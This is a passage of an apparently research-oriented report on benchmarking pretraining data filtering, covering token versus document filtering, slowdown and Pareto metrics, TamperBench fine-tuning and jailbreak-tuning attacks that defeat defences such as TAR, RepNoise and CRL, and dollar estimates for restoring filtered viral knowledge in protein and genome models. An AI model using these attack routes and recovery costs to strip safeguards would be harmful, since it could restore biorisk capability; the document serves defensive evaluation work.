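Documents are fairly easy to label, because a language model can classify each one as medical or not. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as drug research. Rathi and Radford used the autoencoder to label a sample of text in three steps.

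1. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their mean).
3. They then added any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This step is meant to catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

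Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs far less. It applies a linear rule to the activations of two small language models, one of which processes text forwards and the other backwards. Both directions matter because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing, depending on the words around it.

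Half of the text used to train these two models came from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The final classifier has 224 million parameters and an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags. ModernBERT-Large, the larger model on which O'Brien and colleagues built their classifier, scored 0.812 when used in the same way.

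Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse token filters than those trained on token-level labels. Random errors did more damage, however. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

### Masking a token and deleting a document

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering tokens. The first, masking, leaves the medical token in place as context. The second masks the token and also replaces it with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word. This hides more medical content but leaves gaps in sentences the model is supposed to learn from. A benchmark that allows the second method would have to reserve a placeholder in the vocabulary.

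Deleting whole documents is more wasteful than filtering tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It also missed medical tokens in many other documents, since about 77% of all documents contained at least one.

To compare token filtering and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting and measured its loss on medical and biology papers. For any given rise in medical loss, token filtering raised biology loss less than document filtering did.

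They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and gave the largest ones some instruction tuning. After either kind of filtering, these models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering did more damage to written answers. For example, when asked how adults usually get botulism, one token-filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

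After refusal training, the placeholder model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model simply learns to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, smaller token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to refuse only those from one branch of medicine.

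### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that token filtering slowed learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold in their largest model. Document filtering slowed it about 30-fold.

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their medical loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie roughly on a line, L = kC^(−α), where C is compute and k and α are constants.
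2. Train a filtered model with compute C₁ and measure its medical loss.
3. Read off the compute C₀ at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss.
4. Divide to get the slowdown, S = C₁ / C₀.

The filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This ratio does not show how much compute an attacker would need to restore the lost knowledge, since fine-tuning can do so with far less compute than pretraining.

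The slowdown grew with model size. On medical text, loss fell more slowly with compute for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. If filtered loss falls as C^(−β) and unfiltered loss as C^(−α), with β smaller than α, the slowdown is proportional to C^(1 − β/α), which keeps rising as long as both trends continue.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern with document filtering and other subjects. They removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language from the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a large one also learns the subject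 itself. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

The figure of 7,000 is best treated as rough because it seems to depend on extending the line well beyond the data. When training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one seven-thousandth of the compute for a 1.8-billion-parameter model would train a model of about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in Rathi and Radford's series had 61 million.

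The calculation also magnifies small errors in the loss. If α were 0.1, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 2.4 times that of the unfiltered model, and a 5% error in that loss would change the slowdown by about 60%.

Loss may also exaggerate how much knowledge the model has lost. A model that is never trained to predict medical words will give them very low probabilities, even if it has learned some of the facts. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure inherently favours masking, so they added exams and written answers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in removing Spanish from a bilingual model. It adjusts the model's overall preference for each token before measuring the loss, so that a general bias against certain words is not mistaken for missing knowledge.

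Slowdown is still a useful unit for a benchmark because it puts different subjects and model sizes on one scale. It can also measure capability cost. For example, Shilov and colleagues report that their method, which confines biology knowledge to a removable part of the network, slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

Slowdowns are comparable only if everyone measures them against the same loss curve. Roland and colleagues used the loss of one unfiltered model at successive points in training, while Rathi and Radford used the final losses of models of different sizes. Filtering a few topics out of a set of children's stories gave the equivalent of only a 1.3-fold slowdown. We can't infer much about the filter's quality from this, because stories about aliens share most of their language with other stories.

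The organisers should therefore train the unfiltered series once and publish the curve. If an entry has a higher loss than the smallest model in the series, they should report only a lower limit. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, that would be "more than 890".

### Comparing entries on two axes

Let F be an entry's score on the forget domain, where lower is better, and R its score on the retain domain, where higher is better. Entry A dominates entry B if

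F_A ≤ F_B and R_A ≥ R_B,

and at least one of the two is a strict inequality. In other words, A is no worse on either score and better on at least one. The entries that no other entry dominates make up the Pareto frontier. A filter with an adjustable threshold gives a series of points, one per setting, and a better classifier should shift the whole series towards low F and high R. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the same test for choices of data: a selection is an improvement if it makes one score better without making the other worse.

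Here are four invented entries, with scores as percentages of the reference model's. The average uses the reversed forget score, so higher is better.

| Entry | Forget score (F) | Retain score (R) | Average, equal weights | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 84 | 90 | Yes |
| B | 40 | 98 | 79 | Yes |
| C | 24 | 90 | 83 | Yes |
| D | 10 | 82 | 86 | No, A dominates it |

The average ranks D second, although nobody has a reason to choose it over A. It ranks C third, although C is the best choice for a developer who can accept a 10% loss of ability, because A loses too much and B removes less. No choice of weights would put C first, because C beats A only if the forget score counts for less than 23% of the total and beats B only if it counts for more than 33%.

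A method can be on the frontier and still be of little use. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) compares several methods for making a trained model forget selected facts. One is on the frontier despite leaking 99.9% of the information, because it does the least damage to everything else. At the other end, the method with the lowest leakage, 38%, has a perplexity of 79 on retained text, meaning that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 79 equally likely tokens. The paper's own method leaks 47% with a perplexity of 3.3.

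The same paper ranks methods by leakage among those whose perplexity stays under a limit, and checks that the same method wins at every limit from 5 to 50. A safety benchmark could likewise set several limits on capability loss, say 1%, 5% and 10%, and name the best entry at each.

A single number can also summarize a whole curve. If A, B and C were three settings of one filter, the filter could remove none of the knowledge at limits below 2%, 60% at limits from 2% to 10%, 76% from 10% to 16%, and 96% from 16% to 20%. The average over limits from 0 to 20% is 66%. Rathi and Radford used a similar measure, the area under the curve, to compare classifiers. But the result depends on the range of limits. From 0 to 10%, the same filter averages 48%. An area is therefore reasonable for comparing versions of one filter, but poor for choosing a model to release.

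Entrants would have to train one model per setting to draw a curve, so the benchmark should require several settings only at the smaller scales. If it used medicine as the forget domain, it would also need a removal limit above 15% of tokens, since medicine takes up more of the training text than most hazards do.

### Benign biology needs its own score

The retain score is often an average over many subjects, most of them far from the one the filter removed. If a test weights 20 subjects equally and the biology score falls by 20 points while the others stay the same, the average falls by 1 point. A small loss on general tests, like the one O'Brien and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence about the neighbouring subjects.

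Glarou and Jaggi repeated token filtering in their own models and scored the subjects separately. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct exam answers in a model of about 1 billion parameters. Both filters removed 20% of the tokens.

| Filter | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

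The general column suggests that token filtering does very little harm. But for both filters, the rise in biology was about a third of the rise in medicine, so the token filter was stronger without being more selective. Neither filter dominates the other here. This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal medical loss and used different models and tests. Settling the question would require varying both thresholds in Glarou and Jaggi's setup.

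A general statement about capability can easily hide damage to subjects close to the filtered one. In their main text, Rathi and Radford report no noticeable loss on retained subjects, but in the caption to the same exam results they note a slight loss in biology after token filtering.

The organisers also have to decide which subjects count as neighbours of the filtered one. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and compared a weak filter with a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They plotted results for these neighbouring subjects separately from general knowledge. A benchmark should do the same and apply its limit on lost ability to each group, so that good results in history or law can't compensate for the model no longer being useful to a biology student.

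### How to show that a loss is small

Papers on filtering often claim to have preserved a model's other abilities. For example, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline, while preserving beneficial capabilities. Such claims are less reassuring if the tests could have missed a large loss.

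"No significant loss" means only that the measured loss could be due to chance. A short test makes this easy to achieve, because almost any loss could be due to chance. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the entrant. The organisers state in advance the largest difference they would accept, the margin, and the entrant has to show that the true difference is smaller. When only losses matter, statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The entry passes at the usual 5% level if

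d + 1.645 × SE < margin,

where d is the measured loss and SE its standard error. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the reference model gets 60% of biology questions right.

| | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 450 | 10,000 |
| Entry's accuracy | 57% | 58.5% |
| Measured loss, in points | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard error, in points | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Statistically significant loss? | No | Yes |
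| Largest plausible loss, in points | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Within the margin? | Not shown | Yes |

The first entry has no statistically significant loss, even though it may have lost 8 points. The second passes despite a statistically significant loss because that loss is almost certainly small.

Testing for gains is also useful, since an entry that clearly outperforms the reference model on retained subjects has probably benefited from better text in general.

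These standard errors cover only the choice of questions, not the variation between training seeds. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, near the top of the range reported in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, the second entry's largest plausible loss rises from 2.6 to 3.1 points, and the entry fails. With three runs each of the entry and the reference model, that loss falls to 2.8 points, and the entry passes.

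This variation also makes the frontier less certain. Roland and colleagues trained most of their models three times and published 90% intervals, but had the budget for only one run per model at 2 and 5 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each of their models once. When entries are close together, one run of each is not enough to show which dominates.

The more entries a competition has, the more likely it is that some reach the frontier by chance. If 20 entries were equally good and their scores varied by 0.5 points between runs, the best would look about 0.9 points better than it was. The organisers could estimate this variation by training the reference model several times at a small scale. They should then retrain the frontier entries with new seeds and publish only the new scores, because choosing entries by their original scores favours those that were lucky.

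## TamperBench: a common set of fine-tuning tests

A model's measured tamper resistance depends on which attacks the testers try, how long they keep going and what they count as success. Until recently, each team that proposed a defence usually made its own choices, and outside testers later overturned some of the results. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead ran one set of attacks on 21 open-weight models and tested whether they would still refuse harmful requests. A model trained on filtered data should be unable to answer such requests, so a benchmark for data interventions could copy much of this procedure but would need a different score.

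### Why earlier claims were hard to compare

According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, yet the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. The difference in units may explain part of this gap, because one step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps.

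Results can differ for reasons other than units. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested two defences, mostly against kinds of attack that the original papers claimed the defences could withstand. One was RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activations on harmful questions towards random noise. The designers' code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings they tried, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

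The other defence was TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers so that later fine-tuning will not restore its knowledge of weapons. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) described it as the first method to withstand their red-teaming and claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each. The defended model started at about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the level of random guessing. The best run of each attack raised its score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The abstract of the TAR paper, as published in 2025, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

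The original TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same text. Two attacks used LoRA and largely broke the defence, but they had little effect on the average.

Qi and colleagues also found that neither defence had removed the hazardous information. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to weapons restored much of the TAR model's score, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of RepNoise's effect. Unrelated text can't teach a model hazardous facts, so the model must still have had them. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same recovery with circuit breaking, but not with filtering.

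Qi and colleagues compare evaluating tamper resistance to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Anyone claiming tamper resistance should likewise specify the attacks and the budget.

### How TamperBench finds the worst case

Hossain and colleagues first released TamperBench in February 2026 and published it at the KDD conference in August. It covers nine kinds of tampering:

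- Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as an ordinary user might, either updating all the parameters or using LoRA.
- Three fine-tune it on harmful answers, in one case in another language.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request arrives in a particular framing.
- One disturbs the model's internal representations while it answers, without changing the weights.

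For each model and each fine-tuning attack, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings and uses earlier results to choose later ones. Each trial lasts at most 1,024 steps. There is no search for the attack on internal representations, because each of its runs takes seven or eight times as much computation.

After every trial, the test code measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing they are. It measures general ability by accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

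If trial c produces harmfulness h(c) and accuracy u(c), and the model's accuracy before the attack was u₀, the result of the attack is

H = max { h(c) : u(c) ≥ 0.9u₀ }.

It is the highest harmfulness among the trials that kept at least 90% of the model's original accuracy. For a model that scored 45% before the attack, the cutoff is 40.5%.

Without this limit, the search can pick broken models. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model may agree to everything and still be of little help to an attacker. They use the limit to stop the search from exploiting weaknesses in the harmfulness measure, and don't think every real attack has to meet it.

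With 560 questions, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is nearly half the permitted loss. A model that has lost too much ability could therefore pass by chance.

### Results for models and defences

All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the models, though ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the others.

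These scores measure how harmful a model can become, not how much the attack changed it. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64 before any tampering. Small models can also look safer than they are. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

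Hossain and colleagues found that the effect of post-training on tamper resistance differed between model families. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than their base versions, while post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful, especially at the smallest size. The base and post-trained Llama models refused at similar rates, but post-training had apparently made the models better at answering questions, including harmful ones. Organisers should attack each entry both before and after the shared post-training stage, since neither result predicts the other.

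The defences did little. The table compares one of them, CRL, with an undefended model, and adds a Qwen3 pair for scale.

| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no defence | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 0.76 | 0.85 |

CRL did help against harmless fine-tuning, lowering average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

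Shared tests do not settle every question. The abstract of an earlier version of *TamperBench* described Triplet, now called CRL, as a leading defence.

The size of the attack also matters, because a defence can look successful if it is tested only against a weak one. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker version of one attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or more for every defence in the comparison.

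### From refusal to ignorance

A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to change its behaviour. TamperBench's fine-tuning attacks use 1,350 examples each, which is enough for that but could hardly teach a model virology. After such an attack, a filtered model would probably answer every question but get the hazardous ones wrong. StrongREJECT might still rate it as very harmful, because none of its three criteria directly measures whether an answer is correct. Organisers who kept this score could wrongly conclude that filtering achieves nothing. Hossain and colleagues list the lack of tests on models without hazardous knowledge as a limitation of their study, though their toolkit can run WMDP.

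The obvious replacement is accuracy on forget-domain questions. Let a be the entry's accuracy after an attack, a₀ the accuracy of the reference model before any attack, and g the accuracy of random guessing. The share of the missing knowledge that the attack restored is

r = (a − g) / (a₀ − g).

If guessing scores 25%, the reference model 45% and the attacked entry 35%, then r is 50%. The organisers should also attack the reference model. If its score also rises by 10 points, the attack is adding new knowledge as well as making up for the filter.

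*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) already uses hazardous knowledge as its safety measure. It tests a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, so a model that resists the attack for 400 steps gets more credit than one that fails after 50, even if both end in the same state. A data benchmark should also test repeatedly, because this shows how much training it takes to restore the knowledge.

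Their way of combining the scores is less suitable. At each point in the attack, they multiply the error rate on WMDP-Bio by the average accuracy on three ability tests, then add up the results. A model with a 50% error rate and 60% accuracy on the ability tests gets 0.30, the same as a model with a 75% error rate and 40% accuracy, even though the second model does no better than random guessing on the forget domain. High error rates can also result from damage to the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed's TAR model had an average error rate of about 92%, well above the 75% expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer. A benchmark should keep the two scores separate and treat any accuracy below chance as chance.

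#### What to keep from TamperBench

A data benchmark should keep the utility limit but use different tests. When tampering lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by at least 10% too. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not follow MMLU-Pro, so the separate limit for neighbouring subjects is needed here too. The organisers also need easier tests for small models, which may score so close to chance on MMLU-Pro that a 10% loss is meaningless. Hossain and colleagues also published results for a 20% limit and for no limit, and a data benchmark could do the same.

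Harmless fine-tuning is more informative when the intervention aims to keep the model ignorant. It should leave r near zero, and a large rise would suggest that the intervention had hidden the knowledge without removing it. In the disposition measurement, harmless fine-tuning would check whether good behaviour survives ordinary use, which was its original purpose. That measurement could also still include StrongREJECT, once the shared post-training has taught the models to refuse.

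The benchmark should report the worst case beside the average. The worst case matters most for a dangerous capability, since one successful attacker can share the modified weights. The average roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would have to do. To avoid the problem with TAR's 28 attacks, organisers should average within each class of attack before averaging across classes, so that twenty near-copies of one attack don't outweigh the rest.

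#### How much searching is enough?

The worst case found depends on the number of trials. If trials differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 5 will be about 3.5 points above the average and the best of 40 about 6.5 points above it. Every entry and the reference model must therefore get the same number of trials. The organisers should also repeat the most successful settings with new random seeds, given what Qi and colleagues found when they did this.

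Attacks on filtered models also need to be longer than TamperBench's. The main fine-tuning attack in Deep Ignorance used about 305 million tokens. By the 6ND approximation, one such run takes about 0.2% of the computation needed to pretrain a model at DataComp-LM's 7B-1x scale. Running forty trials for each of eight attacks of this length would take about 70% of that computation, which is far too much for every entry.

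It takes less computation to run 40 trials at a tenth of the length and then run the best four in full. For eight attacks, this comes to about 14% of the pretraining computation. The best settings for a short attack may not be the best for a long one, so one or two of the full-length runs should use settings chosen at random.

The budget should be stated in tokens and dollars, since the number of steps means little without the batch size. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calculates an attacker's cost as the price per step times the number of steps needed. It puts the 10,000 steps in Deep Ignorance at about $200, at least twice Maiwald and colleagues' estimate. The author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size. Casper (2025) said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that curating training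 data improves tamper resistance by a factor of about ten, but an attacker may still be able to afford ten times a very small sum.

### A fixed list of attacks or a growing one

With a fixed public list, entrants can test their own models before submitting them, and scores from different years are directly comparable. But entrants may prepare only for the listed attacks. Qi and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which testers design for a particular defence after studying how it works. They did this with TAR. Its resistance seemed to come largely from instability at the start of fine-tuning, and an attack that avoided the instability succeeded much more consistently. They note that researchers who defend image classifiers have had the same problem for a decade, with published defences failing when attacks are changed slightly.

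New kinds of attack also keep appearing. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. Casper and colleagues add that pruning, merging models and reducing numerical precision can weaken safeguards.

A fixed list of attacks is less risky in a data competition than it was for TAR. Entrants can't change the training algorithm, so they have few ways to make fine-tuning unstable. In the removal track, the attacks mainly test whether the knowledge is absent, and an entrant can't do much to prepare for one attack without also preparing for the others. Entrants who add or annotate text have more ways to build in a response to a known attack.

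The best arrangement is a fixed core of attacks repeated every round, plus one or two new ones each year. Organisers would announce the attack classes and budgets in advance and choose the details after entries close. They would run each new attack on every entry, the reference model and the previous round's leaders, because a lower score could otherwise mean either a worse entry or a harder test. An attack designed for one entry would count towards every entry's score. The core scores would remain comparable between years, and the new attacks would have a version number. Organisers would then report a result as "50% restored after 300 million tokens, attack list 2" rather than just "tamper-resistant".

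## Filtered protein and genome models: what it costs to restore a removed capability

Researchers can convert a tamper-resistance result stated in tokens into a price. Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several other institutions, did this in October 2026 for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. Developers usually release the weights of these models, and some have cited data filtering as a justification, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

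### Protein models with and without viral data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn by predicting amino acids hidden from them. Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 of these models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model processed about 315 billion tokens, and each size had its own reference model trained on unfiltered data.

The team used four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of all sequences. The third removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble them (4.8%). The database records which organism each protein comes from, so the filters made far fewer mistakes than a text classifier would.

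The table shows how removing all viral proteins affected the models' performance on them. Loss is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. The last column gives the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations by effect and laboratory measurements.

| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
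| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 nats means the filtered model typically assigned the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. The changes in correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, and this change passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02.

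The gap grew because the reference models learned more about viruses as they got larger, while the filtered ones learned much less. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the reference models at ranking viral mutations and 99% as much at ranking non-viral ones. This supports the earlier concern that small models may have little capability for filtering to remove. Short training runs can also hide the effect. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised viral loss by 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps and by 0.147 after 150,000.

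Averages were misleading here too, because one virus family accounted for about 77% of the total rise in loss at the largest model size. A benchmark should therefore publish separate scores for parts of the forget domain. Filtering more widely also had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised viral loss only 1.6 times as much.

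Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the steady trend across five sizes is more convincing than any one figure.

### From operations to dollars

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences that the filter had removed. They counted a model as recovered at the first test where it did at least as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. Recovery took longest for the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on viral proteins. The model had not recovered after 3,000 steps, but it had after 5,000.

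1. The 5,000 steps processed 1.31 billion tokens. The approximation 6ND gives 6 × 3 billion × 1.31 billion, or about 24 × 10¹⁸ operations (24 exaFLOPs). The team's own formula, which adds a term for the model's attention layers, gives about the same.
2. An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second at the precision used. The team assumed that training would achieve 34% of this, or 336 trillion.
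3. Dividing 24 × 10¹⁸ by 336 trillion gives about 71,000 seconds, or just under 20 hours on one chip.
4. At $4 per hour, the cost is $79.

The same calculation for 3,000 steps gives 14 exaFLOPs, 12 hours and $47. Recovery in this experiment therefore cost between $47 and $79.

The next table covers one group of viral proteins that was slow to recover. The team published the compute figures, and the other columns follow from the prices and test intervals above.

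| Parameters | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | up to 0.13 billion | up to 0.04% | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

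The dollar figures depend on the assumed chip speed and rental price. Meta achieved 38% to 43% of peak speed when training Llama 3, and at 43% the top figure would be $62 instead of $79. Chip rental prices also change from month to month. Organisers should therefore publish the number of operations first and convert it to dollars at a stated price. The figures cover only one successful run. An attacker who needed 40 full-length trials to find good settings would spend about $3,200.

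### The price of reversing Deep Ignorance's filter

Maiwald and colleagues made a similar estimate for the language models in Deep Ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one run updating all the parameters would take close to 10 chip hours, or $50 at $5 per hour, and concluded that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. Counting operations gives a similar figure, since training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 13 exaFLOPs, which would cost $42 under the assumptions used for the protein models.

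However, $50 is the cost of only the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which left the filtered models below the reference model. The evidence suggests that matching the reference model would cost more than $50, but nobody has measured how much more.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. Maiwald and colleagues say that some attackers may not have one, and that some may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

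### Evo 2: recovery without a reference model

Two teams had already tried to undo the filtering of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. Both teams used the 7-billion-parameter version.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Evo 2 on close relatives of the test viruses. After 50 steps, the model's perplexity on the test viruses was as low as on harmless sequences from its pretraining data. This took 0.72 H100 hours, or less than $3 at $4 per hour. In another experiment, 2,000 steps raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164. This took 28.9 H100 hours, or about $116.

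Neither result is a recovery cost in Maiwald and colleagues' sense, because no one had trained an unfiltered Evo 2. Perplexity on harmless sequences is a poor substitute for that baseline, since some kinds of DNA may be easier to predict than others, whatever the model was trained on. For the mutation test in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson compared Evo 2 with ESM 2, a smaller model that has a different architecture and reads proteins instead of DNA, so the two models' results could differ for many reasons besides filtering. Wei and colleagues also caution that a correlation of about 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

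Wei and colleagues also argued that Evo 2 already had some of the knowledge before fine-tuning. Using 5,600 laboratory measurements of viral mutations, they fitted a simple linear rule to the original model's internal activations. The rule predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM 2 did, but part of its success may have come from those measurements. Fitting the same rule to an unfiltered Evo 2 would show how much the filter had removed.

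Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful viruses and tested it on 12 others. They fine-tuned a control model on viruses that infect only bacteria. Median perplexity on the 12 test genomes was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the model trained on harmful viruses. The control therefore showed about a third of the improvement, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Perplexity fell to 2.16 on the genomes used for fine-tuning, which means that much of what the model learned did not carry over to other viruses.

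In a second test, the model had to identify mutations with a particular effect in a virus it had never been trained on. The model trained on harmful viruses scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.8 for a specialised tool. The control did no better than chance.

The control separates the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning itself, but it can't show how much of the lost ability came back. For that, the calculation needs the reference model's perplexity, P₀:

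share restored = (3.83 − 3.55) / (3.83 − P₀).

Fine-tuning would have restored 85% of the loss if an unfiltered Evo 2 had scored 3.5, but 21% if it had scored 2.5. Outside researchers can rarely afford to train a large model again to find this unfiltered score, P₀, but a fixed-recipe benchmark would already have the reference model.

### A score for recovery cost

Let c₁, c₂, … be the amounts of fine-tuning computation at which the organisers test an entry. If cₖ is the first at which the entry matches the reference model on the forget domain, then

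cₖ₋₁ < recovery cost ≤ cₖ.

The benchmark should publish this interval rather than only its upper end. If the entry has already recovered at the first test, the result is "at most c₁". If it never recovers, the result is "more than" the largest amount tried. The 3-billion-parameter protein model did not recover until the last test, so a slightly shorter attack would have produced a "more than" result.

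Testing at equal intervals works badly when the amount of training needed to restore a capability varies a lot. Maiwald and colleagues usually tested every 500 steps, which was too coarse for their two smallest models. Testing each time the number of tokens doubles would cover the range from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in about 11 tests. A score can also reach the target briefly by chance, so an entry should have to match the reference model on two tests in a row.

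#### Which version of the reference model to match

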